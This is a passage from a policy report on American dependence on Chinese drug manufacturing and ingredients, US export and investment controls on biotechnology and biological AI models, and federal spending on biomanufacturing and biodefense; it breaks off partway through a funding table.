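NSCEB's 79% figure for dependence on Chinese contractors comes from a 2024 survey by the trade association BIO. According to the trade publication Fierce Pharma, 134 people from 124 companies responded. Of these, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese contract manufacturer, and about 9% had more than 25.

A company with one small laboratory contract counts toward the survey's 79% as much as a company that makes all its drugs in China. Most respondents worked for firms with fewer than 250 employees, which seldom have their own factories. BIO had about 1,200 members at the time, and those using Chinese contractors had the most reason to respond. The survey is good evidence that using Chinese contractors is common, but it doesn't show how much American drug production takes place in China.

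BIO also asked how long it would take to change contractors. For laboratory work and clinical trials, 85% of respondents said between six months and six years. For drugs already on the market, 52% said two to eight years. Legal 500 quotes NSCEB as writing that American companies would need "at least eight years" to replace WuXi AppTec, whereas eight years was the top of the range in BIO's survey.

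BIO was lobbying for a slow transition when it published these estimates, and the long grace period in the House bill followed the survey, according to Fierce Pharma's *BIOSECURE Act hurts US biopharma industry's confidence in Chinese partners*. Companies know their own manufacturing better than Congress does, but respondents who feared a sudden ban had a reason to give high estimates.

US customers have since increased their spending at WuXi AppTec. They provided about 65% of its revenue in 2023. In the first half of 2026 they provided 77%, or RMB 22.3 billion (about $3.2 billion) out of RMB 28.9 billion, according to WuXi AppTec's *Announcement of the Unaudited Interim Results* (2026). Their spending was 56% higher than a year earlier.

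The growth continued after the Pentagon listed the company in June. WuXi AppTec (2026) reported revenue of RMB 45.5 billion for the first nine months of the year, which implies growth of about 38% in the third quarter. Its order backlog rose from RMB 66.4 billion to RMB 76.7 billion during that quarter, although a judge blocked the listing five weeks into it.

American companies have kept working with Chinese contractors, although 50–60% of US drugmakers said in a 2024 survey by the consultancy L.E.K. that they probably would not do so over the next three years. This may be partly because a few older projects became very successful. One customer, whom WuXi does not name, accounts for more than a tenth of its revenue. WuXi reportedly makes the active ingredient in Eli Lilly's diabetes and weight-loss drugs Mounjaro and Zepbound (Fierce Pharma, *BIO survey to elucidate US biopharma's reliance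 on Chinese CDMOs*). But old contracts don't fully explain it, because American companies also accounted for much of its sister company's record number of new projects in 2025 (Fierce Pharma, *WuXi Bio's record number of new projects in 2025*).

Companies that want to leave Chinese manufacturers may struggle to find replacements. In a 2026 survey by BioPlan Associates, 49% of respondents had difficulty finding a contractor with free capacity for growing mammalian cells, up from 39% in 2024, according to Legal 500. Antibody drugs need this capacity. WuXi AppTec mostly makes drugs by chemical synthesis, so the shortage affects WuXi Biologics' customers more than WuXi AppTec's.

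WuXi AppTec is moving some work out of China. Its factories and other long-term assets abroad rose in value from RMB 7.7 billion to RMB 9.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while those in China fell slightly. A Chinese-owned factory in the United States would be less exposed to a Chinese export ban, but it would not help a customer comply with the BIOSECURE Act, because the Act's bans apply to a designated company wherever it manufactures.

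### How a company moves one drug

An American company might want to move production of an approved antibody drug from a contractor in China to one in South Korea. The times below are rough industry norms for such a move, and switching production of a simple pill can be faster.

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a contractor | The company inspects the factory, negotiates and reserves a production slot | 3–12 months |
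| Transfer the process | The new contractor receives the cells, recipe and test methods, and adapts them to its equipment | 6–12 months |
| Test runs | Staff make the drug on a small scale, then at full size, and fix problems | 3–6 months |
| Validation | The factory makes several full-size batches, usually three, and shows that they match the old product and keep in storage | 6–12 months |
| Approval | Regulators review the evidence and may inspect the factory | 4–12 months |

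The steps add up to between just under two years and four and a half years, though some can overlap. The approval step varies because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide most such changes within four months, but every other country where the company sells the drug must also approve the new factory. If no contractor has room and someone has to build a factory first, the total can easily reach eight years, the top of BIO's range.

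Validation is slow because living cells make the antibody, and a small change in how they grow can alter it. Chemical tests might miss a difference that matters to patients, so regulators want evidence from full-size batches. The company normally keeps buying from the old contractor until the new factory is approved, so a planned move poses little risk to patients. The risk is much greater if the old supply stops before then.

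Contractors rarely publish their prices, so the typical cost of a move is hard to estimate. A company that switches has to pay for test runs and for two contractors at once, although it can often sell the validation batches after approval. For a drug still in development, the delay may cost more than the work. Fierce Pharma reported in 2024 that companies were paying around $100 million for a voucher that could cut four months from an FDA review, or about $25 million per month. Only companies with very promising drugs buy these vouchers, so a month's delay would cost most companies less than that.

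These times help explain why Congress protected most existing contracts for five years after the BIOSECURE Act's bans begin. A company that began moving when the bans started in 2028 could normally finish by 2033, but not if it had to wait for a new factory. The protection may also encourage companies to delay leaving their Chinese contractors. Mondaq points out that it covers options a company has already negotiated, so a customer could exercise one before the deadline and stay with its contractor longer.

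### Ingredients for cheap medicines

Generic drugs make up about 90% of the prescriptions Americans fill. NSCEB says that up to 90% of some common medicines come from China. Whether that is true depends on the medicine and on what counts as coming from China.

Pills are made in stages. Chemical companies make starting materials, and other factories turn these into the active ingredient, which treats the patient. A final factory mixes the ingredient with fillers and presses the mixture into pills. China's role is smaller at each successive stage, as the economist Wosińska (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the House select committee on China in March.

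| Stage | China's role in the US supply |
|---|---|
| Starting materials | Sole source of nearly 41% |
| Active ingredients | In perhaps a quarter of generic drugs by volume |
| Finished injections | 12% of generic drugs by volume |
| Finished pills | 3.5% of generic drugs by volume |

India makes about 61% of the generic pills that Americans take. It makes most of the active ingredients it needs and imports only about 35%. Brookings' *US drug supply chain exposure to China* (2025) explains that about 70% of those imports come from China. Some of the most alarming estimates come from mistaking that figure for China's share of all the ingredients India uses. Heinrichs and Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, claim that India gets 70–80% of its active ingredients from China.

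The difference is large. Using Brookings' slightly higher figure of 65% for India's share of American generic pills, the two readings give:

- if 70% of all India's ingredients were Chinese: 65% × 70% ≈ 46% of pills
- if 70% of its imported ingredients are Chinese: 65% × 35% × 70% ≈ 16% of pills

Stephen Schondelmeyer of the University of Minnesota has estimated that 46% of daily doses of generic drugs in the US use source materials from China, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. His estimate also covers the chemicals used to make active ingredients, so it could still be about right for those earlier stages of production.

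Even the figure of a quarter is uncertain. US Pharmacopeia (USP), a non-profit that sets quality standards for medicines, traced active ingredients to factories and put China's share of total volume, including both brand-name and generic drugs, at 8% in 2024. For another 16% of generic volume, USP could not tell where the ingredient was made. USP put China's share above 10% in 2025, so the dependence is growing.

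NSCEB's 90% figure is plausible for antibiotics. *Foreign control of antibiotic supply* (2026), from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, puts China's share of the world's antibiotic active ingredients at 80–90%. Brookings warns that people have repeated an unverified figure of this size for antibiotics as if it covered every drug. Its search of FDA records found 36 drugs whose active ingredient seems to come only from China, 12 of them antibiotics, and around 360 drugs with no sign of Chinese production of the active ingredient. The records can miss companies that make their own ingredients, so the list of 36 may be too long.

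NSCEB's statement is therefore defensible for "some" medicines, but it does not describe the whole supply well. It also focuses on active ingredients, although China's position is stronger one stage earlier, in the chemicals used to make them. Chinese factories took over many of the most dangerous steps, including work with highly toxic chemicals and reactions that can run out of control. Makers of statins and common antidepressants rely on one such step, which adds fluorine to molecules. A Chinese export ban could also stop an American factory that makes active ingredients but buys its chemicals from China.

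Whether China would impose such a ban is a separate question. Brookings found no American drug shortage in the past 20 years that export restrictions seemed to have caused. Most shortages began with quality problems at factories making injections. BENS, an organization of business executives concerned with national security, links many of the record 323 shortages in 2024 to delays or interruptions in getting ingredients. Both accounts could be right, since ingredients can arrive late without any government restricting exports.

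China sells the United States few finished drugs directly, so to cause a shortage there it would have to restrict chemical exports to India and Europe. Wosińska expects such restrictions to turn a bilateral dispute into a wider one. A wider dispute would make a ban more damaging to China, although its 2025 controls on rare earths also affected American allies.

### Drugs discovered in China

American companies that license Chinese drugs depend on China as a source of new drugs. Once a company has bought the rights to a drug, it can have it made elsewhere, using the same steps as for any other drug. A ban on future licensing deals would not take existing medicines away from patients, but it could reduce the number of new ones.

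The Chinese company has often already hired a Chinese contractor, and Legal 500 notes that this deepens reliance on Chinese manufacturing. The best time to move production is before large trials, because there is less to validate again. But companies, especially small ones, may not want to pay for a second manufacturer for a drug that will probably fail.

American companies license drugs discovered in China, and building new factories would not replace those discoveries. If the companies had to stop licensing them, they would need to find comparable drugs at home or in other countries and pay more for early research. That cost is much harder to estimate than the cost of moving a production line.

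### Tariffs, deals and stockpiles

The cost of replacing Chinese ingredients in generics depends mostly on the added cost per pill. Americans took about 187 billion generic pills in 2024. If a quarter contained Chinese active ingredients and replacements added one cent to each of those pills, the extra cost would be about $470 million a year, or $2.3 billion at five cents each. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they leave out the starting materials used to make the ingredients.

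Even a few cents can be too much for a manufacturer to absorb, because generic companies compete on price and buyers rarely pay extra for a safer supply. A company that moved production on its own could lose its customers. Patients, insurers or taxpayers would therefore have to cover the added cost. Congress set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductors through the CHIPS and Science Act, but Wosińska says it has provided nothing comparable for generic drugs.

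The Trump administration considered tariffs, which would raise the price of imports rather than subsidize domestic factories. In September 2025 Trump announced a 100% tariff on imported brand-name drugs, exempting companies that were building American factories. Pfizer soon agreed to lower some prices and invest $70 billion in the United States in return for a three-year reprieve from the tariffs. Other large companies reached similar deals. The promised investments could bring a lot of manufacturing to the United States, but mainly of brand-name drugs, many of which the companies had been making in Europe.

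Tariffs are poorly suited to generics. Wosińska argues that broad tariffs would have driven some foreign generics off the American market without persuading companies to build factories in the United States, because companies could not be sure the tariffs would last. Tariffs would also miss much of the dependence on China, because customs officials usually set the rate by where the active ingredient was made. If that ingredient was made in India from Chinese chemicals, the pill counts as Indian.

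By March 2026 the administration was concentrating on a stockpile. Trump had ordered officials in August 2025 to choose about 26 critical drugs and store a six-month supply of their active ingredients. A stockpile is cheaper and quicker than building factories, and it works no matter what interrupts the supply. But six months' supply would run out long before production could be moved, so the reserve mainly gives the government time to ration the drugs and find other sellers.

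### Which countermeasures depend on China

The strongest link between drug manufacturing and biodefense is in old, cheap antibiotics. Brookings' list of drugs that seem to come only from China includes streptomycin and gentamicin, both standard treatments for plague and tularemia. Doctors have alternatives, such as ciprofloxacin and doxycycline, which also treat anthrax. But ciprofloxacin contains fluorine, so its makers may depend on China for an earlier production step. The Brookings list also includes baloxavir, a newer influenza drug that could help in a pandemic.

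Vaccines for the best-known threats depend less on Chinese manufacturing. The US government buys its anthrax vaccine from an American company and its smallpox vaccines from that company and a Danish one. The manufacturers may still use some Chinese supplies, but China does not control the final product.

Moving antibiotic production out of China would improve readiness if it included the starting materials. Some of that production could go to countries other than the United States. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Critical vulnerability in drug supply chain puts US at China's mercy*, which is based on USP's data, suggests making the active ingredient in amoxicillin in Mexico, because companies there are already expanding production and American factories can make the finished drug. The United States makes 42% of its own generic injections, so it has factories that could turn stored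 ingredients into usable doses.

Contract manufacturing matters more for threats nobody has prepared for. In February 2020 Vir Biotechnology, a San Francisco company, hired WuXi Biologics to help develop and produce antibodies against COVID-19. Spare mammalian-cell capacity outside China would give a company in Vir's position another option if the US and Chinese governments both wanted the same factory. A plant that makes weight-loss drugs would be much less useful, because its equipment and staff can't quickly switch to making an antibody.

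Drug companies that leave Chinese contractors pay for most of the move themselves, so it takes little directly from the biodefense budget. Government spending on generic drugs could take more. When Trump ordered the ingredient reserve, the office in charge of it also ran the national stockpile and paid for new vaccines and treatments. Unless Congress gives that office extra money, ingredients for common drugs will compete with those programs for funding. Wosińska recommends ranking drugs by how badly patients would suffer without them, how many people need them and how easily the supply could fail. A plague antibiotic would score low on the number of people who need it in a normal year, so a list drawn up for everyday shortages could leave it out.

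## Export and investment controls on biotechnology and biological AI models

The BIOSECURE Act limits what Americans buy from Chinese biotechnology companies, while export and investment controls limit the machines, know-how and money that Americans supply to China. These controls cover some laboratory equipment and may soon cover most American investment in Chinese drug companies, but they barely apply to biological AI models.

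### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology with possible military uses. "Technology" here means the know-how for developing or making a listed item. An exporter checks whether an item matches an entry on the list, and then whether that entry requires a license for the destination country. For some countries BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses the license.

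An item that is not on the list still needs a license if the buyer is on BIS's Entity List of restricted organizations, or if the exporter knows that someone will use it to make biological weapons. In 2021 BIS put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List, partly because of what it called "purported brain-control weaponry", as Mondaq reports. Plexon, a Texas company, then sold the academy eight systems for recording brain activity, worth about $180,000, through a distributor in Asia without a license. Plexon accepted a $1.7 million penalty in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*. BIS will waive the penalty if the company completes an outside audit and commits no more violations for five years.

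The main exemption from these export rules generally covers software and technical information that a scientist or company has made freely available to the public. Without it, a biologist would need a license to publish a paper that someone in China might read. Sales within the United States are also exempt, but explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague there can count as an export.

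### Older controls on pathogens

Most countries that control biological exports take their lists from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. Its members are the European Union and 42 countries, including the United States. They agree on which pathogens, toxins and types of equipment to control, and each member enforces the list through its own laws. China does not belong to the group, though it has similar lists. In 2021, following a decision by the group, the United States also began to control certain software for machines that make DNA.

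The Australia Group aims to keep these items from anyone who might build a weapon, whether a government or a terrorist group. The newer American controls are meant to slow the military and technological progress of a few named countries, above all China. The United States has adopted them without waiting for the group's other members.

### The January 2025 rule on laboratory machines

The Commerce Department's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) placed new controls on two kinds of laboratory machine. It took effect on 16 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office.

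The first machine is the flow cytometer, which passes cells in single file through laser beams. Scientists attach fluorescent labels to the molecules they want to find, and detectors record the light from each cell. With more detectors, a machine can tell more labels apart and so measure more features of the same cell. A spectral cytometer records the full range of colors from each label, which helps separate labels that look nearly alike. The rule covers cytometers and cell sorters that have at least 26 detectors or channels, or that are "specially designed" for spectral work.

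The second machine combines liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture, with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. The rule covers only machines specially designed for "top-down" research, in which scientists measure whole proteins. In most protein research, scientists cut proteins into pieces before measuring them, which shows less about how a cell has modified each protein.

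BIS presumes that it will deny licenses for exports to China. Exports to close allies need no license, and exporters can use standing license exceptions for many other countries. The rule does not cover machines that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized for medical use, so a Chinese hospital can normally still buy an authorized cytometer. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licenses a year.

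BIS (2025) tied these cytometers to AI because, according to its announcement, they let scientists rapidly produce large, information-rich datasets. In the rule, BIS warns that rival countries could train AI on such data to enhance human performance, connect brains to machines and design new materials. It lists "possibly biological weapons" last. That order seems about right, because scientists use these machines mostly to study human and animal cells and their proteins, so the data would probably help more with drug discovery than with designing a virus.

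The threshold of 26 detectors is easy to check, but a manufacturer could avoid it by selling China a machine with 25. The "specially designed" test is harder to apply. Many of the best mass spectrometers can measure both whole proteins and protein fragments, so an exporter may not be able to say which use its machine was designed for.

BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments. President Trump took office four days later and froze new regulations, but WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) concluded that most of BIS's last-minute controls appeared to fall outside the freeze. The rule still seems to be in force in late 2026.

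In April 2025, NSCEB similarly proposed that the Commerce Department consider blocking sales to China of specific, highly sophisticated American biotechnology items, rather than biotechnology in general. The January rule is narrow enough to fit that description, but it fits NSCEB's other conditions less well because companies outside the United States also sell these machines.

### Why biological AI models mostly escape export controls

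An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the exemption for published material applies. A laboratory in Beijing can therefore download Evo 2, the largest open DNA model described earlier, without anyone applying for a license.

BIS has tried once to control model weights directly, through the AI Diffusion Rule it issued in January 2025. The rule mainly concerned chips but also covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS rescinded the rule, while National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out that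 a decision not to enforce a rule does not formally repeal it. The difference has little practical effect on model weights for now.

The threshold would have exempted Evo 2 even if its developers had kept it closed. They used about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold was about 45 times higher:

10²⁶ ÷ (2.2 × 10²⁴) ≈ 45

A DNA model trained on the same data as Evo 2 would need about 1.8 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ training operations, compared with Evo 2's 40 billion. The rule could have covered the largest general-purpose models, but no biological model was close to the threshold.

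The Treasury uses a much lower threshold for biology in a different set of rules, which limit American investment in China. Investors may not put money into a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained primarily on biological sequences with more than 10²⁴ calculations, according to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026). The models compared earlier would fall on different sides of that line:

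| Model | Where developed | Training calculations | Share of BIS's 10²⁶ threshold | Above the Treasury's 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | United States | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2% | Yes |
| ESM3 (largest version) | United States | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1% | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM | China | 6 × 10²³ | 0.6% | No |

BioMap's xTrimoPGLM, the only Chinese model in the table, falls below even the Treasury's threshold for prohibiting an investment. An American who invested in BioMap because of that model would have had to notify the Treasury but could have gone ahead.

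No American export rule or bill from 2026 appears to single out biological models. Exporting a closed biological model can still require a license, for example if a developer sends the weights to an organization on the Entity List. But a foreign customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally receives only its outputs, so the developer has not exported the weights.

Since 2020, BIS rules have covered certain computer files for making guns even after someone posts them online. BIS could try to use a similar rule to control the open weights of biological models that the government considers especially dangerous. Developers might challenge such a rule as a limit on free speech, and it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The rule would have to take effect before a model's release, when the developer can still choose to withhold it.

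Without such an exception, a rule like the one from January 2025 gives developers an odd incentive to release powerful models openly. They may need a license to send a closed model to one trusted laboratory abroad, but they need none to publish it worldwide.

### The Treasury's proposal on investment

The Treasury's investment rules, which cover chips, quantum technology and AI, took effect in January 2025 under an order President Biden signed in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* explains that the rules arose partly from concern that investors bring technology and know-how as well as money. In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the same defense bill as the BIOSECURE Act.

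The COINS Act names five fields, and biotechnology is not one of them. But the Act lets the Treasury add technologies that enable a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology. The proposal goes further than NSCEB, which had recommended limits on investment in some Chinese biotechnology. According to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026), the proposal would stop American investment firms from putting money into most Chinese biotechnology companies.

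The Treasury's proposal would add biotechnology to the COINS Act's prohibited technologies mainly through one broad category, the use of a "biological system" to develop or make pharmaceutical compounds. The Treasury does not define "biological system", and the compounds range from ordinary small-molecule drugs to vaccines and gene therapies. Other categories cover dangerous agents, brain-computer interfaces, sequencing equipment and biofuels. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026) also lists certain flow cytometers and mass spectrometers, some bioinformatics tools and automated laboratories.

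The proposal would also drop the computing thresholds for AI. The Treasury now thinks that no single measure identifies advanced models, because developers can improve them in other ways, such as training on synthetic data. According to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, investing in any company in China that develops any AI system would become illegal. This would include BioMap, whatever the size of its models.

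The Treasury's reasons include concerns about biological weapons and supply chains. These concerns are serious, but it is hard to see how investing in a Chinese company's new cholesterol drug would help China's army or spies, which is the test in the COINS Act. According to Arnold & Porter, the Treasury's limited explanation may lead to a narrower final rule or a legal challenge. The Treasury has asked whether it should cover only advanced biotechnology, and it concedes that restrictions could harm public health or American companies, according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*.

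The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. Deals completed before the rules take effect should generally be safe, according to Jones Day's *Treasury Draft Regulations Would Prohibit Certain U.S. Investments in Biotech Sector* (2026). Once the rules are in effect, an investor who breaks them could face a penalty of twice the value of the deal and an order to sell the investment.

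The US Treasury's proposed outbound investment rule may ban some investments even if they are $50,000 or less. ETV Bharat's *US Treasury Proposes A Rule To Crack Down On High-Tech Investments* (2026) reports that the rule would apply only above $50,000, but National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) says that the exception for smaller investments covers only the duty to notify the Treasury.

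### Whether to screen licensing deals

Under the Treasury's proposal, an American fund could not, for example, buy a 10% stake in a Suzhou start-up developing a cancer antibody, but an American drug maker could still pay the start-up for the right to sell the antibody in the United States. The deal would probably be illegal if the drug maker also took shares in the start-up or agreed to share the project's profits. The Legal 500's *Implementing COINS* (2026) warns that an agreement can count as a joint venture even if the partners create no new company and issue no shares.

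The exemption for plain licenses is large. Foreign companies agreed to pay Chinese companies about $7 billion upfront in 2025, and that money can finance a Chinese laboratory just as an investment can. If the aim is to cut off American money, the exemption undermines it. The stronger defense of the exemption is that the American company gets a drug in return, with the right to sell it and often to manufacture it elsewhere. A license also does not make the buyer a part-owner with a reason to help the rest of the Chinese company's business succeed.

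Some members of Congress also want these deals reviewed. In May 2026 Representative John Moolenaar asked the Treasury to pay particular attention to licensing deals, which he thought risked "accelerating China's dominance" of drug innovation (Mondaq, 2026). On 2 June he and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA), which defines biotechnology to include the research, development, manufacture and sale of every drug and biological product. According to Mondaq (2026), the bill would give the Treasury a year to write rules focused on licenses, joint ventures and investments that could shift innovation, clinical capabilities or manufacturing know-how to Chinese companies.

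That focus fits some licenses much better than others. An American company that licenses its manufacturing process to a Chinese partner sends know-how out of the United States, while one that buys the rights to a Chinese drug mostly brings know-how in. Screening both kinds of deal under one law could delay access to new medicines without keeping much technology from China. Supporters reply that American companies that buy their new drugs in China may stop looking for them at home, and that the United States could then depend on China for discoveries as it does for rare earths. BINSA was still pending in Congress in late November 2026, according to Legal 500.

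### Whether the controls slow China

Chinese laboratories that lose access to American machines could buy spectral cytometers from Sony and mass spectrometers from Shimadzu, both Japanese companies. American rules can cover a foreign machine if enough of its controlled parts or technology come from the United States. Otherwise, Japan would have to adopt a similar control. Cytek, an American company that pioneered spectral cytometers, already has a factory in Wuxi, China. Chinese makers such as Mindray sell cytometers for hospitals, and they have a reason to develop better ones if Chinese laboratories can't buy American research machines.

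Scientists usually name their instruments in their papers, so a simple way to check the control's effect is to compare Chinese papers from before and after January 2025. If Chinese laboratories have switched to Japanese or domestic machines without losing much quality, the control has mostly cost American companies sales. If they are still relying on older machines several years from now, it has worked better than critics expect.

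Chinese companies can replace American investment more easily than specialized machines. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its current program, across all the technologies covered. That count excludes deals that investors abandoned because of the rules, but it gives little reason to think that Chinese companies depend heavily on American investors. The proposal would also keep an exception for publicly traded shares, so Americans could still invest in many Chinese drug companies after they went public.

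Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in ETV Bharat that capital can speed up a rival's military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". His argument is more persuasive for young companies that need an experienced investor's contacts and advice. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, calls trying to hold back Chinese biotechnology "wishful thinking" in Global Times' *Proposed US biotech investment curbs on China risk shutting American investors out*. John Crowley, who heads the American trade association BIO and often warns about China's rise, expressed the industry's own concern about restrictions in a statement quoted by BioSpace, saying, "We cannot restrict our way to success."

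China can also retaliate against American companies. In March 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it banned Illumina from exporting sequencers to China, where the company made about 7% of its sales. It lifted the ban that November during a trade truce. After the United States banned imports from BGI and its affiliates in October 2026, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures", Tang reports.

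On 16 October 2026, six days before the Treasury's proposal, China proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, five of them in biomedicine, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies had to start registering such exports at once. Under the plan, Chinese companies could license their technology platforms for cell and gene therapies or gene-silencing drugs to foreigners, but not sell them. Both governments proposed to restrict ownership while leaving unrestricted most licensing deals, which bring money to Chinese companies and new drugs to American ones.

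### Whether denying China keeps tools from other misusers

Export and investment controls aimed at China do very little to stop a terrorist group or a lone novice, who would have little reason to buy a spectral cytometer or invest in a Chinese drug company.

Controls could indirectly reduce biological risk by slowing the development of Chinese biological models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many AI models, so a delay in development could also delay a model's release to everyone else. But the effect would be small if Chinese developers could train on public databases, and foreign users could still download Evo 2. Controls could also increase biological risk. If American suppliers of DNA synthesizers lost the Chinese market, Chinese competitors might grow and sell more widely, and American safeguard rules would not apply to them.

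The Australia Group's lists are more useful against non-state misuse, because they are based on the danger an item poses and apply to many destinations. The American ban on knowingly supplying a biological weapons program covers even unlisted items and applies to every foreign destination. Neither covers sales within the United States, and an exporter cannot act on a purpose that the buyer hides.

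China's October proposal includes one control of this older kind. It would ban exports of technology for certain genetic modifications of pathogens and for some gain-of-function work, and the exceptions for drug companies would not apply, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). China's technology export list applies to buyers in every country, so the ban could also keep dangerous know-how from a group that neither the US nor China wants to have it.

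## Where the money went: biomanufacturing or biodefense

Export and investment controls cost the US government very little because companies and investors bear most of the expense. The other half of NSCEB's strategy, making American biotechnology grow faster, needs public money. Budgets are therefore one way to check whether presenting biosecurity as a contest with China brought it more funding, and whether that funding went to biomanufacturing or biodefense.

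Federal money passes through several stages, and an amount set at an early stage may never be spent. A commission or the president proposes an amount. Congress may then authorize a program, but it usually has to appropriate the money in a separate law. The agency then signs contracts and pays as the work gets done, and it can cancel a contract before the work is finished. Fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2023 began in October 2022.

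### What NSCEB wanted to spend

NSCEB's *Technical Glossary* (2025), a set of appendices to its final report, includes a table of what each of the 49 recommendations would cost over five years. The total is $15.142 billion. Grouped by purpose, the money looks like this:

| Purpose | Recommendations | Five-year cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to make biology predictable to engineer | 4.3b | $5.000 billion | 33% |
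| Manufacturing plants and research on scaling up production | 2.3a, 2.3b, 3.2a, 4.3c | $2.172 billion | 14% |
| Biological data and automated laboratories | 4.1a to 4.1d | $2.025 billion | 13% |
| Biotechnology centers at national laboratories | 4.3a | $1.200 billion | 8% |
| A fund to invest in start-ups | 2.2a | $1.065 billion | 7% |
| Safety, security and responsibility | 4.4a | $1.040 billion | 7% |
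| Everything else | The other 37 | $2.640 billion | 17% |

This section assigns each recommendation entirely to one group, based on the purpose stated in its formal wording. This is crude, because some recommendations serve several purposes. For example, recommendation 5.1b would spend $100 million on expertise in federal agencies, including compulsory biosecurity training. Moving the full $100 million to the safety group would raise that group's share from 7% to just under 8%.

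The table has no line for stockpiling medical countermeasures, detecting outbreaks or developing vaccines. NSCEB had deliberately left that work to other groups. Its safety proposal comes to about $208 million a year, most of it presumably for the new body it wanted in the Commerce Department.

NSCEB requested little money for the recommendations meant to slow China down. It listed $0 for the ban on certain Chinese suppliers, the limits on American investment, the export controls and the protection of biological data. It requested $75 million for better screening of foreign investment in the United States and $10 million for an inquiry into Chinese dumping.

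The table gives $890 million for biological data standards, but another appendix gives $640 million for the same recommendation, and NSCEB does not explain the difference. With the lower figure, the total would be $14.892 billion, slightly below the $15 billion that NSCEB called the minimum.

All of this was a proposal, and Congress had not passed the bills for the investment fund or the data standards by June 2026.

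### What biomanufacturing received

Most of the traceable money went to BioMADE, a non-profit that the Defense Department set up in 2020 to help companies move from laboratory experiments to industrial production. Congress appropriated $400 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 for BioMADE to build plants that many companies can share. A timeline from the Minnesota House of Representatives shows that $300 million of this came in December 2022, which leaves $100 million for fiscal 2024.

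BioMADE has announced three plants. The largest is a 122,000-square-foot site in Minnesota, according to BioMADE. The smallest is in Hayward, California, in the former building of Lygos, a chemicals company that will remain a major customer. BakeryandSnacks' *US government spends hundreds of millions on biotech pilot plants* (2026) reports that Hayward will have tanks of about 4,000 liters, be able to test food-grade products and should open first, in spring 2027. The third is a $40 million project near Ames, Iowa. BioMADE is providing at least half of the money, and Iowa State University and the state's economic development authority are providing the rest.

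The announced investments account for more than half of the $400 million. BioMADE put the investment in Minnesota and California at over $200 million, according to *Non-Profit BioMADE Invests Over $200M in Two Bioindustrial Manufacturing Sites*, and the Iowa plant adds at least $20 million. These figures are commitments to spend, and none of the plants was operating in June 2026, three and a half years after the first appropriation.

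In October 2024 BioMADE also announced $26.9 million for 17 research and training projects, including biodegradable plastics, new products made from waste, and certificates for factory workers (BioMADE 2024). These projects could help the economy and the military, but they have little to do with infectious disease.

The Defense Department has other biomanufacturing programs. In September 2022 it promised $1 billion over five years for domestic factories, plus $200 million to protect them through better biosecurity and cybersecurity. In 2024 it gave 34 companies a total of more than $60 million to plan factories for products the military needs. Building those factories would require much more money. NSCEB's recommendation 3.2a would provide $762 million for commercial factories of this kind.

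The annual defense acts have added more rules than money. The best-known biotechnology provision in the 2026 act, the BIOSECURE Act, restricts purchases but does not fund factories. The House passed its version of the 2027 act by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). The separate bill to fund the Defense Department was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

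### What biodefense received

Most federal money for medical countermeasures goes through the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department. It has three main programs for this work. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. Project BioShield pays for the last stage of development and buys the first supplies, often of products that have no other customers. The Strategic National Stockpile stores these supplies.

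The table below shows annual appropriations in millions of dollars. The amounts for BARDA and BioShield from 2023 onward come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), and the stockpile's amounts for 2025 and 2026 come from an operating plan by ASPR (2026). The stockpile's 2027 figure is the president's $938 million request plus an estimated $62 million in staff costs, both from the *Justification*. The remaining ASPR amounts, all for 2024 or earlier, come from the spending laws for those years.

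| Fiscal year | BioMADE plants | BARDA | Project BioShield | Stockpile | Three ASPR programs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 597 | 770 | 705 | 2,072 |
| 2022 | – | 745 | 780 | 845 | 2,370 |
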